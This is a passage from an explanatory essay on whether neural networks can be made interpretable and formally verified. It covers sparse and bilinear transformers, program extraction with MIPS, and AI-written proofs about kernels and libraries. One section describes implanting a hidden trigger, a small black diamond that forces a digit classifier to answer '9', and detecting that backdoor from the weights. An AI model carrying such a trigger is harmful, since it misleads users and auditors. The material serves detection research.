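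A circuit that has to match the network on every possible input is even harder to find. A proposed circuit can be checked on one known input by running it and the network once. Checking it on every input is itself a verification problem, so the search has to solve one hard problem inside another. This difference helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a sample often turn out not to be faithful in general.

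Many versions of the problem stay hard even for networks with few layers, and many have no efficient method that guarantees a circuit close to the smallest size. However, Adolfi and colleagues found an efficient method for finding quasi-minimal circuits on known inputs. The whole network reproduces its behaviour on those inputs and an empty circuit does not, so if neurons are removed in a fixed order, the circuit must stop reproducing the behaviour at some neuron. The method finds such a neuron by repeatedly halving the range to search, which takes about 20 checks for a million neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing to the behaviour.

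These results rule out a method that is fast on every network, unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly. They don't show that the networks people train are among the hard cases. Adolfi and his co-authors defend their focus on the worst case by saying that researchers know little about which cases are easy, and they argue that the failures of existing circuit-finding methods suggest real networks are hard too. Verification is also NP-complete, yet the best tool solved 94% of the competition's problems. That is some reason for optimism, though people chose those problems partly to suit what verifiers can do.

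Two networks can give identical outputs while one is much harder to verify, because the difficulty also depends on how a network computes its outputs. ReluSplitter, a tool that supplied one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it gives exactly the same outputs but has more neurons that a verifier cannot settle without splitting.

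## Can networks be trained so that they are easier to understand and verify?

A network can become harder to verify without any change in its outputs, so it should also be possible to make one easier to verify. Developers usually design and train networks for performance alone. If they also reward simplicity, the network may have fewer and cleaner parts, leaving researchers less to explain and less to bound in a proof.

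An early attempt, brain-inspired modular training (2023), gave each neuron a position in space and penalised connections in proportion to their length, so that neurons that worked together ended up close together. But pushing a network to be easier to understand can simply move the complexity elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of SoLU, an activation function that increases the share of neurons with a single meaning but lets some overlapping features survive as small values, which a later rescaling step enlarges again.

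### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced the share of weights they kept from all of them to as few as one in a thousand.

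Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called channels. A neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to every channel, often more than a thousand. In the sparse models, a neuron connects to only a few, so spreading one concept across many channels uses up connections that the model needs for other purposes.

To isolate circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They divided the model into nodes, which are single neurons, attention channels, or places where a layer reads or writes one channel. Each node got a switch, and switching a node off fixed it at its average value over the training data. An optimisation procedure then set the switches to minimise

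task error + *k* × (number of nodes left on)

where *k* sets the price of a node. They compared circuits at the same task error, usually 0.15. This error is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right continuation, so 0.15 is what a model would score if *p* were always about 86%.

On average, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuits were also necessary for the task, because switching off only their nodes badly damaged performance.

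One circuit decides how to close a piece of quoted text. Python requires text that opens with a double quotation mark to close with one, and likewise for single marks. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. The activation of one, *d*, is positive for either kind of mark, while the other, *t*, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses *d* to decide where to attend and copies *t* from there. At the end of the text it therefore computes

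Σ *aᵢtᵢ*, with *aᵢ* = e^(*s·dᵢ*) / Σ e^(*s·dⱼ*)

where *i* and *j* run over the positions in the text and *s* is a constant. Suppose *s* is 8, *d* is 1 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere, and *t* is 1 or −1 at the mark and 0 elsewhere. In a text of 256 tokens, the mark gets e^8/(e^8 + 255), or 92%, of the attention. The result is 0.92 for a double mark and −0.92 for a single one, and its sign determines the answer. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

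Even this circuit is connected to the rest of the model. Its four main components have 41 connections in all, 32 of which serve purposes that the explanation leaves out. Only some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

Another circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, shows how an explanation can reveal failures. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. Gao and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also caused the sparse model to make errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. It is therefore impossible to prove that the model always closes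 lists correctly, and the circuit explains why.

### Are the small circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. But the same pruning method also found a circuit for the nonsensical task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a boy's name and "when" after a girl's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsensical task, so pruning had probably assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

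A second test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should match the gender of the first name. The examples used for pruning always paired a boy with a girl, so a circuit could also succeed on them by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. That strategy fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, but many of the pruned circuits used the strategy and got nearly all of them wrong.

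Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The replication also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Zeroing gave smaller circuits than averaging would have, but they may be less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. The smaller circuits found in sparse models are still evidence that these models are less tangled, but circuit size is a poor measure of how much of a model someone has understood.

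In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They deleted one weight at a time, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to describe those places. The program passed only if restoring the weight in the places the program identified recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The program also had to work on new text.

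About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed, as did 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models. Only 1.5% passed in a dense model with the same design as Drori's, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, but a proof would require knowing what the weight does.

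### Layers that can be read from their weights

Sparse training reduces the number of connections. A different approach keeps the connections and replaces the operation that makes them hard to analyse. An ordinary layer of neurons computes *D* ReLU(*Lx*), where *L* and *D* are tables of weights. Which neurons are active depends on the input *x*, so the weights alone don't determine which of them matter. A bilinear layer instead computes

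*y* = *D*(*Lx* ⊙ *Rx*)

where *R* is another table of weights and ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two lists. Each output is then a sum of products of two inputs, with coefficients that anyone can calculate from the weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used a standard technique, eigendecomposition, to rewrite such a sum as

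*y* = *λ*₁(*v*₁·*x*)² + *λ*₂(*v*₂·*x*)² + …

Each *v* is a pattern of length one, and its *λ* is the weight the layer gives to inputs that match the pattern. For example, 2*x*₁*x*₂ equals ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ½(*x*₁ − *x*₂)², so it has two patterns, with weights of 1 and −1. The researchers found that a few interpretable patterns captured much of the structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models.

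This form makes some proofs very short. If *x* has length at most one, *y* can never exceed the largest positive *λ*, which is 1 in the example. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without splitting them into cases, but it depends on the shape of the input region. If each input can vary independently between limits, as pixels do, finding the maximum is NP-hard even for a single output. Stacking layers adds further difficulty because each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the formula, so ten layers produce products of up to 1,024 inputs.

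At least one useful analysis, measuring how similar two networks are, stays manageable in deeper networks. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) calculates this similarity from the weights, one layer at a time, without writing out either network's full formula. The networks must use bilinear layers and a similar replacement for ordinary attention. A similarity of exactly 1 means that, on every possible input, one network's output is the other's multiplied by a fixed positive number.

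The researchers tested this on a classifier of house-number digits. They trained it to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond, which worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then measured the drop in similarity between the versions before and after this training. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a drop of 0.09. The weight-based measure, which used no images containing the diamond, gave a drop of 0.24, and 0.43 for the part of the network that scores the digit 9.

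That is an advantage over sampling, but a similarity of 0.999 would not rule out a hidden trigger, because a score below 1 reflects only an average over random inputs. An auditor would also need a trusted earlier version to compare against. The largest language model in the study had only two layers.

### Do simpler networks have better proofs?

The most direct measurement comes from *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018), which trained small networks to read handwritten digits and used a verifier to try to prove that each answer would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to a tenth of its range. The paper started with a network trained to resist such changes, then added a penalty on the size of the weights, and finally deleted the smallest weights as well.

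| Training by Xiao and colleagues | Ordinary accuracy | Images proved robust | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to small changes only | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 seconds |
| With a penalty on weights | 99.00% | 82% | 22 seconds |
| With small weights also deleted | 98.99% | 89% | 12 seconds |

The verifier could spend up to an hour per image on the first network and two minutes on the others. It averaged close to the limit on the first network, which suggests that it usually ran out of time and rarely found a real fault. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from easier verification, while accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points.

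The next change was a training penalty meant to reduce the number of neurons that a verifier has to split. For a neuron whose input lies between *l* and *u*, the penalty is −tanh(1 + *ul*), which is low when *l* and *u* have the same sign and high when they lie far apart on either side of zero. This made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. With all the changes, the verifier proved 94% of images robust in about half a second each.

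These results show that training can make proofs need much less computation, but they don't show that networks people find readable are easier to verify. A neuron that never needs splitting may still have no recognisable meaning. The connection between readability and ease of verification seems to be untested in transformers. Gao and colleagues, Drori, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim all measured how readable their sparse models were, but none tried to prove a bound on a model's accuracy. *Interactions between crosscoder features* links a training penalty to a term in a proof, but the penalty changes the crosscoder that explains the model, not the model itself.

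Sparsity should help with compounding errors. Suppose a neuron reads *n* inputs, each uncertain by up to *δ*, through weights of equal size whose squares add up to one. Independent errors of size *δ* would typically give a total error of about *δ*, but in the worst case the total is *δ*√*n*. The worst case is about 45 times the typical error for a neuron that reads 2,048 inputs, but only twice the typical error for one that reads four. After two such layers, the ratios are about 2,000 and 4. A sparse network could therefore have much tighter proved bounds even if it were no easier to understand.

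For the simplified quotation-mark circuit above, a proof of a few lines shows that the output has the right sign for every text with exactly one opening mark. A theorem about the full model would also have to bound the combined effect of everything outside the circuit on all those texts. Sparsity reduces the number of connections to consider, but those that remain could still affect the output.

Some kinds of simplicity may also conflict. Checking cases in a proof would be easier if each node had only two possible values. Gao and colleagues found that they could often restrict a circuit's nodes in this way without ruining its performance. Among models of the same size, the restriction generally worked better in those with more nonzero weights, but those models had larger circuits.

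### If readable models stay behind the frontier

The main objection is that nobody will use readable models for important work if they are much less capable. This is hard to dispute for weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues estimate take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At that rate, matching a dense model that cost $10 million to train would cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

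Some of the inefficiency of sparse models is fixable, since many of their neurons end up doing nothing. But graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. The researchers conclude that sparse models can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones. In a comment on *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train new models is a downside, but he accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

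Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits. But it was difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and later models have not clearly exceeded this limit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses transformers with 416 million weights, trained to predict steps of Lean proofs, but 90% of the weights in the sparsest one are zero, leaving about 42 million nonzero weights.

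The objection is much weaker for bilinear models. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models of about 500 million parameters and found that a version with bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same prediction error. Smaller versions did much worse, which Riggs attributes to settings tuned for ordinary attention. Allowing for such complications, Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers sometimes perform worse than the best alternatives and proposes a modified layer to fix this. It is not known whether these results hold at the scale of frontier models. Bilinear layers also do less than sparse training to make a model understandable,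 because a model's formulas can be readable and still mix many features together.

Researchers could still learn from small sparse models what to look for in larger ones, as *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues, and Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of sparse models, up to GPT-3's level of ability. As evidence that the lessons would carry over, they report that sparse and dense models do poorly at predicting the same words and that the long-list failure affects both. This is encouraging, but different mechanisms can produce the same mistakes. A recurring pattern could suggest how to structure a proof about a dense model, but researchers would still have to carry out the proof on that model's own weights.

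Sparse models could also stand in for parts of a dense model. For this purpose, the team trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back at every layer. The training also penalised differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through.

In one test, the researchers gave a four-layer dense model text that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel to its value for a single mark and used the bridge to translate that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar edit had a weaker effect when the goal was to make the dense model continue "return True" as if it were "while True". So the sparse model's parts correspond to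 something in the dense model, but not perfectly.

Training a full stand-in for a frontier model would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues propose training one only for a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. That could be very useful for diagnosis. But a guarantee would carry over to the dense model only if someone proved a limit on how far the two models can differ on every input the guarantee covers, and the bridges between them were only trained and tested on examples.

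Riggs suggests avoiding the comparison with frontier models. A system that writes mathematical proofs can be less reliable, because a checker easily catches its mistakes. A self-driving car needs high reliability, but it doesn't need unrelated abilities such as writing poetry. A small, readable model trained for one such task could be good enough to use, and developers could then prove properties of the model they actually deploy.

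## Can a network be replaced by verified code that does the same job?

Tegmark and Omohundro would rather not deploy a neural network at all, even a small, readable one. In their plan, a network learns how to do a task, AI tools turn what it has learned into ordinary code, and a formal proof establishes that the code meets a specification. Developers then run the code instead of the network. They call this part of their proposal controversial, but favour it because the inner workings of language models look far too messy to verify easily.

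### Learning with a network, running without one

The deployed program would be proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such a program comes with a formal proof that it meets certain specifications, and the recipient can check the proof before running the program. Necula had modest properties in mind, such as type safety, which means roughly that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro think machine learning can now find proofs of much more ambitious properties. They would eventually like powerful hardware to run only code that comes with a proof.

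Producing such code takes four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires.
2. Write a specification that the code must satisfy.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

People traditionally handled discovery, specification, coding and proof themselves. Machine learning is now better than people at discovery for many tasks, since nobody knows how to write by hand a program that translates or converses as well as a trained network. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave the specification to people, with help from AI. In 2023 they regarded writing the code and the proof as the hard parts.

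Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are needed for learning but not for executing what has been learned. A network's outputs change gradually as its weights change, so a training procedure can calculate which way to adjust each weight. Program text gives no such guidance, and the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length. But after training, the weights are fixed and the network is just one way of carrying out a calculation. They therefore expect conventional software to do the same job just as well, and sometimes perhaps better, as it already does when interpolating between data points in a few dimensions.

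A learned algorithm doesn't have to run on a network, but it doesn't follow that a more convenient program exists. A trained network is already a program, consisting of a fairly short piece of matrix arithmetic and a very large file of weights. Someone could rewrite the arithmetic in Lean and prove it correct, but the proof would hold equally well for harmful weights. The new code therefore needs a structure that a proof about behaviour can use. Language models also do some learning while they run, by picking up patterns from the text they are given. Replacement code would have to reproduce that ability as well as the facts a model has stored.

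Still, the plan has a large advantage over compact proofs. A compact proof is about the network, so anything the explanation misses weakens the bound. In this plan the proof is about the extracted code, so if the code gets 1% of cases wrong that the network got right, the product is slightly worse but the guarantee still holds. However, the specification has to cover anything that could do harm, because a faithful extraction copies the network's faults along with its skills.

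Ordinary code is also easier to prove correct because programmers write it in parts, while a trained network comes without such divisions. Good programmers divide a large program into functions and have some argument for why each is correct. If a proof has 40 steps with two options at each, a blind search may have to try 2^40, or about a trillion, candidates. If the proof splits into two 20-step halves that can be found separately, the search shrinks to 2^20 + 2^20, or about two million.

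### From a trained network to a Python program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested extraction directly, with Tegmark as a co-author. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a network on examples of a task and converts it into Python without human help. It uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as memory. If *xᵢ* is the current item, *hᵢ* the hidden state and *yᵢ* the output, then

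*hᵢ* = *f*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *xᵢ*)  and  *yᵢ* = *g*(*hᵢ*)

where *f* and *g* are small networks made of ordinary layers.

One task is to add two binary numbers. At each step the network receives one digit of each number, starting with the units, and outputs one digit of the sum. To find the smallest network that can do this perfectly, MIPS tries larger and larger designs, with five random starting points for each, until one makes no mistakes on 65,536 test examples. It then searches back for the smallest design that still succeeds.

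The weights of that network usually look random, partly because many sets of weights compute the same thing. For example, doubling every number in the hidden state makes no difference if the weights that read the state are halved. MIPS uses this freedom to rewrite the network in a simpler standard form, and then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. This can make the final program much simpler. When the task was to add up the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted without this simplification had five interdependent variables and constants such as 190 and 483. With it, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

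MIPS next looks for discrete values hidden in the continuous states. The adder's 10,000 recorded states fall into four tight clusters, which MIPS treats as the four possible values of two bits. Each cluster could stand for any of the four pairs of bits, so MIPS tries all 24 labellings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. In that labelling, one bit is the output digit and the other is the carry.

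For other tasks, the states lie on a regular grid and represent whole numbers. For example, the states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so each can be written as 1.5*k* + 0.2, with *k* equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS uses a version of this calculation that also works in several dimensions, where the grid may be skewed and some of its points may be missing.

Once the states have labels, *f* and *g* become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the simplest formula that reproduces each table. Let *c* and *d* be the incoming digits and *b* the carry from the previous step. The formulas for the adder are

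*a* = *b* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *d*

*b′* = 1 if *b* + *c* + *d* > 1, and 0 otherwise

where *a* is the output digit and *b′* is the new carry. This is the method of column addition that children learn at school, in binary. MIPS puts the formulas into a Python loop, and the extraction is complete.

A short proof now covers numbers of any length. The two formulas imply that

*a* + 2*b′* = *b* + *c* + *d*

which anyone can confirm by checking the eight combinations of *b*, *c* and *d*. Number the steps from 0 to *n* − 1, multiply the equation for step *i* by 2^*i*, and add up all the equations. Every carry except the last appears once on each side and cancels, and the first carry is 0. This leaves

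Σ 2^*i* *aᵢ* + 2^*n* *bₙ* = Σ 2^*i* *cᵢ* + Σ 2^*i* *dᵢ*

so the output digits, with the last carry in front, always form the correct sum. Michaud and colleagues proved the adder correct for all binary numbers in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that does part of the proof automatically. They had to do the rest by hand, and they list full automation as future work.

Even for this program, correctness depends on the exact theorem being proved. The Python version returns ten binary digits and drops the last carry, so it gives 0 for 1,023 + 1. That is correct if the specification requires only the last ten binary digits of the sum, but wrong if it requires the whole sum.

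### Where extraction works and where it fails

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where solving a task meant producing a Python program that passed every test. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 30 when asked to work out a program from examples. Both solved 19 of the tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19.

Michaud and colleagues say that their benchmark can't show MIPS to be the better programmer, because language models can write many kinds of program that MIPS can't. GPT-4 Turbo, which is far behind current models, also had only three attempts at each task and saw one pair of ten-item lists per attempt, whereas the networks trained on thousands of examples at a time. MIPS's score of 32 out of 62 is more informative. The team left out any task that a network had failed to learn perfectly, so every failure on the benchmark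 is a failure of extraction.

Some of these failures are on very easy tasks. MIPS couldn't extract a program for finding the largest or smallest number seen so far in a list, though GPT-4 Turbo solved both tasks. MIPS also failed to extract a test for whether a number is even. In some cases the hidden states were nearly discrete but too noisy, so a few entries in the lookup table were wrong and no simple formula fitted. A person could guess the rule from such a table. In other cases the network didn't use discrete states at all. For example, to find which of two digits was more common in a list, the network used continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot represent.

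The networks were tiny. Sixteen of the tasks needed a hidden state of only one number, and the largest hidden state had 81. Some of MIPS's methods also quickly become unworkable as the number of states grows. The states of two bits can be labelled in 24 ways, those of three bits in 40,320, and those of four bits in about 21 trillion. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so any network has finitely many states in principle, but a hidden state of 1,000 16-bit numbers can take about 10^4,816 values, too many for any lookup table to hold. A larger version of MIPS would have to find structure in the states without listing them.

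Michaud and colleagues suggest extending the method to transformers, larger networks and continuous quantities. They describe their work as a modest first attempt, which seems fair. They showed that the complete route from training to proof can work, but for an algorithm that people already knew.

### Vericoding

The rest of the plan doesn't depend on extracting anything from a network. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. He contrasts this with vibe coding, in which someone describes a program in plain English and gets code that may have bugs.

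In the benchmark that Tegmark reports, AI succeeded on 27% of vericoding tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. Dafny's automatic tool fills in many steps that a Lean proof has to spell out, which probably explains part of the difference. On the simpler task of proving that existing code meets its specification, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

Tegmark also describes vericoding as a way to extract the knowledge and algorithms inside neural networks, but the benchmark doesn't measure this. The AI starts with a specification and can write any program that meets it, so an 82% success rate in Dafny is evidence only of how well the AI writes code and proves it correct.

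### How cheap proofs about code have become

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C when it was proved correct in 2009. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, recalls that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. That is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for every line of code. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. For most software, the bugs would cost less than the proofs needed to remove them, so hardly anybody used formal verification.

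Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would change this, since a proof checker would catch anything a language model made up.

Within a year, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) provided a close comparison with seL4. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of code that, unlike seL4, was not designed to be verified. The proof is 1.6 million lines long and took 102 days, including the time spent building the method. If both researchers worked every day, they verified about 33 lines of code per person-day, compared with two for the seL4 team.

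One of their theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The proof covers the compiled kernel on up to eight processor cores, with interrupts and power failures at any moment. It rules out wrong output but doesn't guarantee any output, so a machine that produced no output would also satisfy it. It also doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another. The comparison with seL4 is rough because the theorems differ.

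AI agents wrote the proofs, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in dividing the problem into layers. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, checked the proofs. The work found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the processor.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that covered many more programs. Its authors include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had both worked on compact proofs. The team started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on enormous numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each test calls a library through a particular entry point and already defines what counts as a failure. The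 team turned these definitions into specifications, and Claude wrote proofs that no input could cause a failure.

*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries. They show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length as 180 million lines, an average of about 750,000 per entry point.

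| Project | Code | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| Anthropic and Theorem (2026) | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | 180 million | A few weeks |

The property proved in the last project is much weaker than those proved for the two kernels, since a library for opening photographs could return a blank picture every time without ever crashing. The proofs also apply only to the chosen entry points, and only to a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Claude patched the bugs it found, some of which had gone undetected for years, so some of the proofs are about corrected code rather than the version people were using. The figure of 239 is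 not a success rate, because the team also had specifications for other entry points but couldn't produce proofs for them.

Stronger properties can also be proved. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. A person guided an AI agent in writing the specifications, and a team of agents at Google DeepMind then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof without human guidance. The theorems include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. They apply to the existing library's machine code, with no changes to make the proof easier. Readers still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves.

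Keles (2026) wrote in November, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, that AI had made formal verification mainstream but that verified systems still have bugs. Kleppmann had expected that deciding what to prove would become the main difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro's two hard steps now look much easier than they did in 2023, at least for software whose purpose we can state exactly.

All three 2026 projects began with code people had already written. Programmers had worked out how a kernel should share memory between processes, and cryptographers had designed Signal's protocol. The AI had to explain, in formal detail, why an existing design works. No such design exists for the knowledge inside a large network.

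### Written code and extracted code

Tegmark and Omohundro offer two ways to turn a network's knowledge into code. A language model can write the code itself, or a second AI with full access to a network's weights can work out what the network has learned and write that as code. Both methods produce a program that a checker can approve, but they draw on different sources and suit different tasks.

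A model can write code that does a task differently from how the model would do it itself. The network that Yip and colleagues studied added numbers modulo 59 by approximating an integral, whereas a model asked for a program would write one line that adds the numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 59. The short program is faster, exact and much easier to verify. A short program for finding the largest number in a list has the same advantages. When a task has a known algorithm, writing the program directly is better than extracting the algorithm from a network.

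Extraction is worthwhile when a network has learned something that nobody knows how to write down. Michaud and colleagues stress that MIPS uses no human-written code, so it could in principle discover new algorithms. Their benchmark couldn't show this, because they chose tasks that they expected a network to learn and mostly knew how to solve. Four tasks came from physics, such as predicting the motion of an object under gravity from a list of numbers. MIPS solved three of them, but the physical laws involved were already well known.

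The AI-written version of the zlib compression library, like most of the achievements that make Tegmark's programme look closer than it did, shows that models are getting better at programming and proof, but not that anyone is getting better at extracting programs from a network's weights. A 96% success rate at verifying code, even combined with the progress of interpretability, therefore doesn't mean that the whole route is nearly complete.

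The two approaches may eventually merge. A capable model could examine another network's circuits, guess the algorithm, write it as code and test the code against the network. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a benchmark for this kind of extraction. Researchers would take a verified program, such as one that sorts lists, use it to generate data, and train a network on the data. Other researchers would receive only the network and try to recover the algorithm. Because the original program is known, they could then check whether the recovered algorithm is correct or merely plausible. Scores on progressively harder programs would measure progress in extraction.

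### Does more knowledge become extractable as AI improves?

Tegmark conjectures in his talk that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. People can write a modest fraction of what they know as code, such as how objects fall, while cats can't write any. He thinks an AI close to superintelligence will be very good at analysing what it knows and exporting it as provably safe code. He also argues that if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discovered a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write a program, which they would then verify, rather than put him on board to steer.

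The conjecture is plausible for knowledge like rocket guidance. The laws of motion are short, engineers can state where the rocket should end up, and an expert who understands the method can explain it. Recent models can also write long proofs about difficult code, which suggests that more intelligence helps put reasoning into exact form. But comparing cats with people provides only weak evidence for a trend that is supposed to continue far beyond people. Human experts also don't become steadily better at explaining what they are doing. A skilled driver, for example, may find it harder than a learner does.

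Even if the fraction of a model's knowledge that can be exported grows, the amount that cannot be exported could grow too. Suppose one model has 100 units of knowledge and can export 10%, which leaves 90 in its weights. If a later model has 1,000 units and can export half, 500 remain. The conjecture would be true, but the gap between what the network and the verified code can do would have widened. Companies that compete on capability would then have a stronger reason to deploy the network.

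Tegmark and Omohundro themselves raised the concern that an AI may need something like human-level general intelligence before it can turn its own knowledge into code, since people are the only species that can do this fairly well. Some researchers think it would then be too late to rely on the method for safety. For this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro also want interpretability tools, which don't require a network to understand itself. So far, these tools have produced complete programs only for small algorithms.

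The opposing view is that much of what large networks know has no short program. Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison of large models with the weather or the brain suggests this. A counting argument supports part of the claim. There are fewer than 2^*n* programs shorter than *n* bits, so few of the 2^*k* possible tables of *k* independent yes-or-no facts can be compressed by more than a few bits. If a model has memorised a billion such facts, a program that stores them will generally need about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

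This isn't a serious obstacle for plain facts. Developers could store the facts in a database and write a small program to look them up. A proof that the program returns the stored entry would hold for any entries, just as the adder's proof holds for all numbers, but it wouldn't show that the facts were true.

Judgement is harder to replace with code, because a network deciding whether a photograph shows a cat or a remark is unkind may weigh thousands of weak clues, each of which counts for more or less depending on the others. Tegmark and Omohundro start from the premise that networks do such things better than any program people know how to write. There may still be a manageable program that people haven't found. Olah's group rewrote a family of curve detectors by hand, so at least some of what a vision network does can be expressed as ordinary code. But a person can describe a curve detector's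 job in one sentence, which may not be possible for most of the steps between detecting curves and recognising a cat.

The program's length therefore matters less than whether it divides into parts that each do something definite. The xv6 proof is enormous, but it gives every function in the kernel its own specification, so each function can be verified without considering how the others work. If extraction turned a vision network into a million rules that each slightly raised or lowered the score for "cat", a checker could confirm that the code always finishes and returns a label. But no single rule would have a definite property to prove, and the rules' combined effect would be as hard to bound as the original network. The conjecture holds only if networks' knowledge has many more natural divisions than interpretability researchers have found so far. Cammarata's finding that most neurons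 have one main job, if it holds up, is some reason to expect them.

Developers could also replace only part of a system. Tegmark and Omohundro say that even an inscrutable AI could be required to supply a proof that an action is safe before a device carries it out. For a delivery drone that must stay below 100 metres, a network could choose the route from camera images, while a small verified program checked each command against the drone's height and speed and blocked any that would take it too high. The proof that the drone stays below the limit would hold whatever the network had learned, as long as the instruments were accurate and the drone responded as its model predicted. To enforce a rule against landing on people, however, the program would have to rely on the network to detect whether anyone was below.

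## Would a probabilistic argument do where no proof can be had?

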